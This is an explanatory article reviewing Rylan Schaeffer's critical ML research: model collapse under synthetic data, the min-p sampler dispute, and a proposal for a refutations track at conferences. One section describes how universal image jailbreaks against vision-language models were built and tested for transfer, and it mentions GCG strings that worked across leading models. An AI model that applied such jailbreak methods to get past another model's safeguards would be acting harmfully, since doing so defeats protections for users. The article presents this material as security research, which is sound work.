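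Accumulating data makes the training set grow with every generation, a problem the replace papers avoided. If every generation adds the same amount, the model at generation 100 has to train on 100 times as much data as the first did. Kazdan and colleagues therefore tried a third regime, which keeps all the data but trains each model on a random sample of fixed size. By generation 100, only about 1% of that sample is real. In all five settings they tried, the loss ended up between those of the other two regimes and usually levelled off. The version published at ICML in 2025 describes the degradation as "slow and gradual rather than explosive". This regime is probably the closest of the three to what a developer with limited compute would do, but it has the weakest theory. When Schaeffer and others reviewed the field in 2025, nobody had proved that the loss must level off.

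Another experiment partly supports concerns about synthetic data. The group fine-tuned a Gemma model on many mixtures of real and synthetic examples. Adding about 1,024 synthetic examples lowered the loss when there were 1,024 real examples or fewer, but when there were more, adding synthetic ones nearly always raised it. Training on real data alone sometimes worked better than training on a mixture with ten times as much real data.

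### Can a tiny synthetic share do harm?

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025) analysed a regression on a mixture of real and synthetic data in *Strong Model Collapse*, a submission on which Schaeffer commented publicly. They argue that even one synthetic example per thousand can cause collapse, meaning that "larger and larger training sets do not enhance performance".

A simplified case shows why the error stops falling. Suppose the real answers follow a line with slope 1, the synthetic answers follow a line with slope 1.2, and a share p of the data is synthetic. As the dataset grows with p fixed, the fitted slope approaches 1 + 0.2p, so its squared error approaches 0.04p² instead of zero.

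In this case, when one training example in a thousand is synthetic, the floor is a millionth of the error from training on synthetic data alone. A developer whose model's error is far above the floor wouldn't notice it. But scaling laws describe what happens as data grows, and the floor would eventually stop the improvement. Dohmatob and colleagues also found that larger models can worsen the harm. Their theory suggests that this may reverse once a model has more parameters than it needs to fit its data exactly, the threshold where test error peaks in double descent.

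All of this is consistent with the π²/6 result. Dohmatob and colleagues fix the quality of the synthetic source and study the effect of adding data, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues fix the batch size and study the effect of adding generations. In the latter's loop, bigger batches also improve every model that generates data, so the ceiling falls toward zero as T grows. The practical disagreement is over which assumption fits the web better. The web contains output from many models of fixed quality, which favours Dohmatob's group, but newer models are generally better than older ones, and developers filter what they collect.

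### Eight meanings of collapse

In a 2025 position paper, *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues addressed the confusion over terms. They manually reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of collapse. Three concern the loss on real data: a catastrophic rise, any rise, or a rise without limit. Four concern what the model generates: variety shrinks to nothing, rare cases disappear, distinct kinds of data vanish or blur together, or the model invents things that the real data could not contain. The eighth is a change in the scaling law.

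Whether a result counts as collapse depends on the definition. In one experiment by Alemohammad's group, synthetic images accumulated alongside real ones. A standard measure of image error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same plot as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising. The accumulating regression also counts as collapse if any rise in error is enough, but not if the error has to grow forever.

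Schaeffer and colleagues also found that definitions of collapse shifted within single papers. Shumailov's group defined collapse as a model first losing rare cases and later blurring distinct ones together. But in their bell-curve example, the expected distance from the original grows because the mean drifts, and the shrinking spread contributes only a bounded amount. In their language experiment, the loss settled 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model, and the models increasingly produced text to which the original model assigned high probability. According to the position paper, that result counts as collapse only because of the invented text at the edges of the distribution.

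*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that average error across runs is a poor guide, because developers train one sequence of models and can't average over many. With a bell curve, for example, the spread in a typical run shrinks so fast that the mean soon stops moving. The average drift across runs goes to infinity only because of increasingly rare runs in which the spread grows.

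The position paper also discusses how long collapse would take. When a histogram is repeatedly resampled, a single outcome eventually takes over, but the expected time grows at least roughly in proportion to the number of samples per generation. With web-scale data, that would take trillions of model generations. This is reassuring about total collapse, but much less so about the loss of rare outcomes. An outcome expected to appear once in a sample has a 37% chance of being missing from it, and if each generation's data replaces the last, it can then never return.

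Schaeffer and colleagues think the loss will not blow up if data accumulates, but they expect models to lose some rare data and leave open how much. They based this forecast on earlier papers, weighted by how realistic they judged the assumptions to be. Accumulation is one of their conditions for realism, so the weighting favours their own earlier results, though the case for that condition is strong.

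More recent work has not settled on a definition of collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines it as an error significantly larger than the same amount of natural data would give. This is a demanding standard for accumulation. After ten generations in the regression, the error is 1.55 times its first value, while ten batches of real data would have cut it to about a tenth. The accumulating model's error is therefore about 15 times what it would have been with real data, even though it is bounded.

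*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable when models train only on synthetic data and stresses the need for a high ratio of real data. The first claim agrees with what Schaeffer and his co-authors found in the replace setting. The second is harder to reconcile with their results in the accumulate setting, where the error stays bounded even as the share of real data falls toward zero. Fu et al. (2025) proved in *A Theoretical Perspective* that a constant share of real data is enough for training to converge, but this does not show that a constant share is necessary. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* reports that an outside verifier, such as a human or a better model, can also prevent collapse by adding information that the generator lacks.

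In practice, the two sides recommend much the same thing. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats collapse as a defining risk of training on synthetic data, and describes keeping real human data in the mixture as the standard remedy.

### Image jailbreaks that did not transfer

The warnings of model collapse took a result from a setting where synthetic data replaces earlier training data and applied it to the web. In 2024 Schaeffer and another group of co-authors tested another generalization, that attacks transfer between vision-language models as they do between text models and between image classifiers.

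A jailbreak transfers if it works on models its makers didn't design it for. Transfer matters for security because attackers could develop a jailbreak on an open model, which they can examine in full, and use it on a closed one, which they can usually only query. Researchers had long known that image changes which fool one classifier often fool others. An attack called GCG had also produced text strings that worked on several leading models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Vision-language models accept both images and text, so it was reasonable to expect image jailbreaks to transfer between them.

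*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports tests of universal jailbreaks, single images that work with many different harmful requests, on more than 40 models with various vision components, language models and training data. The images succeeded against the models they were made for but had little or no effect on others, even those that shared a vision component or a language model.

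Image jailbreaks transferred partially between models that started out identical, where one had then trained on extra data or for longer on the same data. They did not transfer between models trained in one stage and models trained in two. The group inferred that the way a model feeds visual information into its language component is critical to transfer. That is plausible, but changing the training schedule can alter the language component too. The group also suggested that images allow too much freedom. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 adjustable values, so a search can easily find a pattern that exploits the quirks of one model.

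The paper's title is suitably careful because it reports only a failure to find transferable image jailbreaks, and that result depends on how people searched for them. The results show that one family of attacks rarely transfers, but they don't show that vision-language models are safe from transfer.

Gupta, Schaeffer and three co-authors proposed an explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025). They distinguish attacks on the input, which all models share, from attacks on a model's representations, the internal numbers it computes from the input. Two models can behave identically while arranging these numbers differently, so a direction with a particular meaning in one model may have none in the other. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, for example, two random directions are typically nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.016.

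The group tested this on image classifiers by attacking either the image or one of several internal layers. Attacks on images transferred, but attacks on internal layers mostly didn't. Of the internal attacks, those on the first layer transferred best, which suggests a gradual decline in transfer with depth more than a sharp boundary. Attacks on language models' representations also didn't transfer.

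Gupta and colleagues argue that image jailbreaks behave like attacks on representations, even though all vision-language models take images as input, because the language component receives the image only as internal numbers from the vision component. They also built attacks on the input of vision-language models that did transfer, and found that attacks on representations can transfer when two models arrange visual information similarly enough. That would explain why the 2024 study found partial transfer between models with the same starting point.

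## Min-p sampling and the proposal for a refutations track

In 2025, Schaeffer and two Stanford colleagues went through *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) line by line. The paper introduced min-p, a sampler, or rule for choosing the next token from a model's predicted probabilities. It had the 18th-highest review scores at ICLR 2025, another leading machine learning conference, which selected it for an oral presentation. The dispute over the paper became Schaeffer's main example in arguing that conferences should publish refutations.

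### How min-p works

Basic sampling draws the next token at random from the model's whole vocabulary, in proportion to the predicted probabilities. A setting called temperature, τ, changes these probabilities before the draw. The sampler raises each one to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Temperatures above 1 move probability from likely tokens to unlikely ones, which makes text more varied, and incoherent if the temperature is high enough.

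Other samplers drop unlikely tokens before drawing. Top-p goes down the list from the most probable token and stops once the running total reaches p, which is often 0.9. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's:

P(token) ≥ p_base × P(top token)

With p_base at 0.1, the cutoff is 8% when the top token has a probability of 80% and 1% when it has a probability of 10%. Min-p therefore keeps more tokens when the probability is spread across many of them than when it is concentrated on one.

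Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a sentence that says a rainbow results from the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something, but stops before naming it. The table shows the probability of each possible next word, in percent.

| Sampling method | "light" | "sunlight" | "water" | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, temperature 1 | 98.3 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Basic, temperature 3 | 34.4 | 8.1 | 3.4 | 54.1 |
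| Top-p 0.9, temperature 3 | 38.2 | 9.0 | 3.8 | 49.0 |
| Min-p 0.1, temperature 3 | 80.9 | 19.1 | 0 | 0 |

At temperature 3, top-p must keep a long tail of improbable words to reach 90%, so more than half the time it picks a word other than "light" or "sunlight". Min-p's cutoff of 3.44% leaves only those two.

The paper claimed that min-p improves both the quality and diversity of text, especially at high temperatures. Its evidence was human ratings, benchmark scores, ratings by a language model, and wide adoption by programmers. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) disputed all four in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*.

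### What the human readers preferred

In the human study, 54 people rated sets of three stories from 1 to 10 for quality and for diversity. The stories were generated at three temperatures, each with a "low diversity" setting (top-p at 0.1, min-p at 0.2) and a "high diversity" one (top-p at 0.9, min-p at 0.05). The version that ICLR reviewed compared min-p only with top-p. Schaeffer and colleagues found in the public data that participants had also rated basic sampling. The paper had not mentioned these ratings, which made up a third of the total. Its authors added them to the results table after the critics raised the matter.

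The paper said that min-p "consistently scored higher" than top-p "across all settings" and supported this with one t-test on all the ratings pooled together. Pooling put top-p at a disadvantage because it included stories generated with a threshold of 0.1, which usually leaves only one or two tokens to choose from. Readers gave those stories about 2 out of 10 for diversity. Nguyen's group itself told the critics that the low-diversity settings were "quite experimental".

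The critics therefore ran 12 tests on the high-diversity ratings, one for each combination of rating, temperature and rival sampler. Five favoured min-p at the 0.05 level, but only one did after a Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests.

This refutes the claim that min-p has a significant advantage in every setting, but it doesn't show that the samplers are equal. Min-p had the higher average in all 12 comparisons, and chance alone would produce, on average, fewer than one p-value below 0.05 in 12 tests, so a small overall advantage seems more likely than none.

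A bigger problem is that all participants read the same three stories for each sampler and setting. Basic sampling has no threshold, so its "low" and "high" diversity stories came from the same procedure, yet at temperature 1 their ratings differed by 0.41 for quality and 0.58 for diversity. Nine of min-p's 12 leads were smaller than that. Neither the pooled test nor the 12 separate tests can account for chance differences between the stories, because they treat only the readers as a random sample.

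The participants' written comments also didn't match their scores. The critics classified the comments by hand and found that more people preferred basic sampling than min-p, and only slightly more preferred min-p than top-p. The paper had said that participants "frequently noted" that min-p's output was more coherent and creative. Its latest version says only that the feedback "provided varied perspectives".

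Nguyen and colleagues responded with a second study, using one full story per setting, more reading time and explicit instructions to penalise incoherence. They also replaced the weak top-p threshold, so that "low" now meant top-p at 0.9 and min-p at 0.1, and "high" meant 0.95 and 0.05. These are the quality ratings:

| Temperature and diversity setting | Basic | Top-p | Min-p |
|---|---|---|---|
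| 1, low | 7.43 | 6.67 | 7.57 |
| 1, high | 7.20 | 7.20 | 7.33 |
| 2, low | 1.03 | 7.37 | 7.50 |
| 2, high | 1.30 | 1.37 | 6.03 |
| 3, low | 1.03 | 1.23 | 5.80 |
| 3, high | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.27 |

Min-p clearly still works at temperatures where the other samplers fail. The critics answer that it wins by a wide margin only at temperatures where its own scores are worse than at temperature 1, so a writer who wants good stories gains nothing. Nguyen and colleagues concede that absolute quality is lower at those temperatures.

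The evidence that min-p produces more diverse output at a higher temperature depends largely on one disputed rating. The paper reports a diversity rating of 7.80 for min-p at temperature 2 in the high setting, the highest in the study. If that is correct, raising the temperature gave up some quality for more diversity. The critics say the public data give 5.80, which would mean min-p scored lower on both quality and diversity than it had at temperature 1. The latest version of the paper still has 7.80.

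The authors attribute the smaller gaps in their first study to software that applied temperature after dropping unlikely tokens instead of before. That could explain why top-p did better in that study than in the second, but not why basic sampling did, since basic sampling drops no tokens. At temperature 2, the quality rating for basic sampling was about 7.8 in the first study and just above 1 in the second. The stricter instructions probably explain some of the drop. The first study may also have used another, unreported cutoff.

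### Equal tuning

The critique began with a Stanford PhD student who spent three months trying to improve on min-p. In the blog version of *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer (2025) writes that the student concluded he could make any sampler win by choosing which results to present. Trying more settings for one method than for another tends to give it a higher best score, even if the two are equally good.

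To remove this advantage, the critics tested basic sampling, top-k (which keeps the k most probable tokens), top-p and min-p on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K. They used nine models, each before and after instruction training, with 31 temperatures and six thresholds for each sampler that has one. For each number from 1 to 100, they drew that many random settings for each sampler, recorded the best score, and averaged it over 150 repetitions. On 15 of the 18 models the choice of sampler made little difference, and on the other three top-p did better.

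Nguyen's group pointed out that the critics had used a prompt format meant only for Llama models. The critics had copied it from the group's public notebook, which the group then corrected. With the standard format, min-p did better on 2 of 12 models, both instruction-trained versions of Google's Gemma 2, and the other results barely changed.

The two sides were partly measuring different things. A search for the best setting will nearly always end at a low temperature, where all the samplers behave much alike, so it misses differences between them at high temperatures. In Nguyen and colleagues' tables for Llama 3.1 8B, the model solved 84% to 85% of the problems with every sampler at temperature 0.5. At temperature 1.5, it solved 75% with min-p at 0.1 and 48% with top-p at 0.9. Both sides' findings can be right, but min-p's advantage matters only to someone with a reason to use a high temperature.

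One such reason is to get many different correct solutions. Nguyen and colleagues measured this on one model, Mistral 7B, with 20 settings for each sampler, and found that min-p gave better combinations of accuracy and variety than top-p. The critics' sweep measured only accuracy, so it does not contradict this result.

The paper's result on GPQA, a benchmark of hard science questions, is also weaker than it looks. At temperature 3, Mistral 7B scored 24.6% with min-p and 0.5% with top-p, but each question has four options, so guessing gets 25%. Min-p kept the model producing valid answers, but the score doesn't show that they were better than guesses.

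The paper's language-model ratings came from AlpacaEval, in which a model picks the better of two texts. Nguyen's group had tried about twice as many settings for min-p as for top-p, and about ten times as many as for basic sampling. The group compared each sampler with basic sampling at temperature 1, but never compared min-p with top-p directly. At that temperature, the paper reported the better of two results for min-p (a 52.01% win rate rather than 50.14%) and the worse of two for top-p (50.07% rather than 50.43%). Schaeffer later called this cherry-picking.

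The choice made little practical difference, because each figure has a margin of error of about 3.7 points. The latest version gives top-p its higher score. It also reports 56.54% for min-p at temperature 1.5, which looks like a real gain over basic sampling. However, a second run of the same setting with a different random seed scored 52.86%.

### Withdrawn figures and a revised paper

The reviewed paper said that more than 54,000 software repositories on GitHub used min-p, with a combined 1.1 million stars (GitHub's version of likes). Schaeffer and colleagues counted only 453,000 stars across eight leading language-model projects. When they asked about the method, the min-p authors said that they had searched GitHub for "min-p", which turns up many unrelated files, and they withdrew both numbers. Three of the four reviewers and the area chair, the senior reviewer who recommends a decision,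 had praised min-p's adoption.

The replacement text cites the star counts of large frameworks that offer min-p as an option. The critics called this "akin to publishing a book and then claiming credit for the library". The latest version partly addresses the complaint by explaining the earlier error in an appendix and citing the frameworks as evidence of min-p's "availability and potential for impact". In 2025 the critics had called the original figures "unsubstantiated". By 2026 Schaeffer was calling them "fabricated". The authors' account of a careless search does not support this stronger charge.

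Schaeffer also alleges that the authors changed the final version after the review ended, "in some cases, silently", and that a comment they posted on OpenReview, the site that hosts ICLR's reviews, was "misleading and incomplete". The authors acknowledged some changes in that comment, and in their paper they thank Schaeffer and Kazdan for "constructive discussions". They stand by their conclusion and cite the developers of a later sampler who reproduced min-p's benchmark gains at medium and high temperatures.

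The evidence supports a narrower claim than the paper still makes. Min-p degrades less than other samplers at high temperatures, but nobody has shown that it produces better text than a well-chosen ordinary setting. According to the critique's discussion, more research is also needed to establish that all samplers perform about the same when tuned equally.

### A track for refutations

Schaeffer and his two co-authors offered the min-p critique as a sample of what conferences ought to publish. In a NeurIPS 2025 position paper, Schaeffer and 13 co-authors proposed a "Refutations and Critiques" (R&C) track at the main machine learning conferences. Journals can print corrections or retract a paper, but these conferences have no permanent editors to do either and can't force authors to withdraw accepted work. Schaeffer and his co-authors doubt that better reviewing could prevent the errors. The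 volunteer reviewers have only a few weeks, and NeurIPS received over 27,000 submissions that year.

Someone who finds a serious error has several options, and the position paper finds fault with each:

- **Saying little.** One researcher found that the creators of a new training method had compared it with a badly tuned rival, but reported this only on Twitter because he thought the field wouldn't value a paper about it.
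- **Waiting until the problem is too big to ignore.** In 2021 Agarwal and colleagues re-examined more than 16 prominent papers on deep reinforcement learning, some of them six years old, and found that many of the claimed improvements did not hold up.
- **Commenting on OpenReview.** Few people see the comments, and no independent expert checks them.
- **Publishing somewhere smaller.** A critique in the online journal *Distill* has 2% of the citations of the paper it criticised.
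- **Using blogs and social media.** The position paper calls this "digital frontier justice", in which an author's following can count for more than the evidence.

Reviewers for the new track would ask whether a critique is rigorous, addresses a central claim, helps future research and concerns influential work. The criticised authors would take part in the review, and the conference would link the critique to the original paper. The track's name leaves out "reproducibility" because a reproducible result can still support a misleading conclusion. The proposal cites as a precedent the datasets and benchmarks track, which NeurIPS created in 2021 after deciding that its main track gave researchers too little reason to work on them.

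An obvious objection is that conferences already accept critical papers. NeurIPS published Schaeffer's own grid-cell critique and gave an award to his paper on emergent abilities. The position paper argues that such work is harder to get through review because reviewers either don't care about the criticised paper or have ties to it. That is plausible, but the evidence is anecdotal, as the authors admit, and nobody has compared acceptance rates.

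The track might also attract petty or hostile submissions, though the proposal's authors expect the review criteria to keep them out. Refutations can also be wrong. For example, the critics of one defence against adversarial images had to revise their claims after finding errors in their own experiments. The proposed safeguards are strict review and a formal role for the original authors.

The position paper shows why that role matters, because it presents the disputes over grid cells and model collapse almost entirely from the critics' side. For instance, it says that models trained on a realistic mixture of real and synthetic data show "little-to-no degradation", although image quality declined in an experiment by Schaeffer's own group. The paper's criteria could also recreate the problem the track is meant to solve, because rewarding critiques for overturning influential work gives critics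 a reason to exaggerate.

One of the position paper's examples also raises the question of a reply. Schaeffer had alleged in an OpenReview comment that contradictory evidence was intentionally suppressed in an ICLR 2025 submission, and the position paper treats this as demonstrated. The area chair recommended rejection, but the conference overruled the recommendation and gave the submission a spotlight. Elsewhere the position paper warns that unvetted accusations can unfairly damage reputations, a caution that applies especially to accusations about intent.

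### Later commentary

In an April 2026 post, *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy*, Schaeffer wrote that the field still had no mechanism for self-correction. He reported that conferences had rejected the min-p critique more than once, and that ICML 2026 had referred it for an ethics review over possible "insinuations of misconduct". Some reviewers disliked the critique's focus on a single paper. After the group added a second case and a general evaluation protocol, a reviewer said the proposed standards were already well known.

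Schaeffer sees this as proof that the system resists correction. But the ethics reviewer's advice to "remove or neutralize targeted/accusatory framing" is close to the R&C proposal's own rule that critiques focus on research, not people. *Max Exaggeration*, which calls the adoption figures "preposterous", might have received the same advice in an R&C track.

Schaeffer also argues in the post that the error spread. *Artificial Hivemind*, a NeurIPS 2025 best paper, found that language models give strikingly similar answers. The researchers tried min-p as a way to increase variety, found that 81% of response pairs were still highly similar, and concluded that the remedy must come from training. Schaeffer objects that nobody had shown min-p to increase diversity. He has a point, because min-p only removes tokens, so any added variety has to come from the higher temperature it allows. But he also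 states flatly that min-p does not increase diversity, repeating the conclusion of the 2025 critique. That claim is stronger than the evidence, because the critics never retested the variety of solutions that Nguyen's group had measured on Mistral 7B.

Schaeffer also criticizes p-less sampling, which sets its cutoff without a hyperparameter and was the subject of an ICLR 2026 oral. He says its authors mostly compared it with other methods at their default settings, and that a tuned top-p nearly matched it on GSM8K with one model (0.264 against 0.267 on the authors' measure). Equal tuning is a less natural test here because the method's appeal is that users have less to tune, which Schaeffer grants would be useful.

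Schaeffer has also used satire. *Pretraining on the Test Set Is All You Need* (2023) describes a tiny model that gets perfect benchmark scores because it trained on the test questions, and in 2026 he followed it with a serious study of such contamination. In an interview, Imbue's *Rylan Schaeffer, Stanford* (2024), he compared refutation to the Michelson–Morley experiment, which failed to find the predicted effects of the ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light, and argued that physics advanced because someone showed the existing idea was wrong. He was also more cautious about emergent abilities than he had been a year earlier, saying that "the jury is definitely still out".

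His main reason for doing critical work is more personal. Schaeffer agrees with the people who often tell him that science corrects itself eventually, but says the delay harms young researchers who try to build on flawed results. His own research career began with failed attempts to reproduce the grid-cell work, and he writes that others blamed the failures on incompetence and laziness. After his critique appeared in 2022, more than a dozen people told him privately that they had failed to replicate the same papers.
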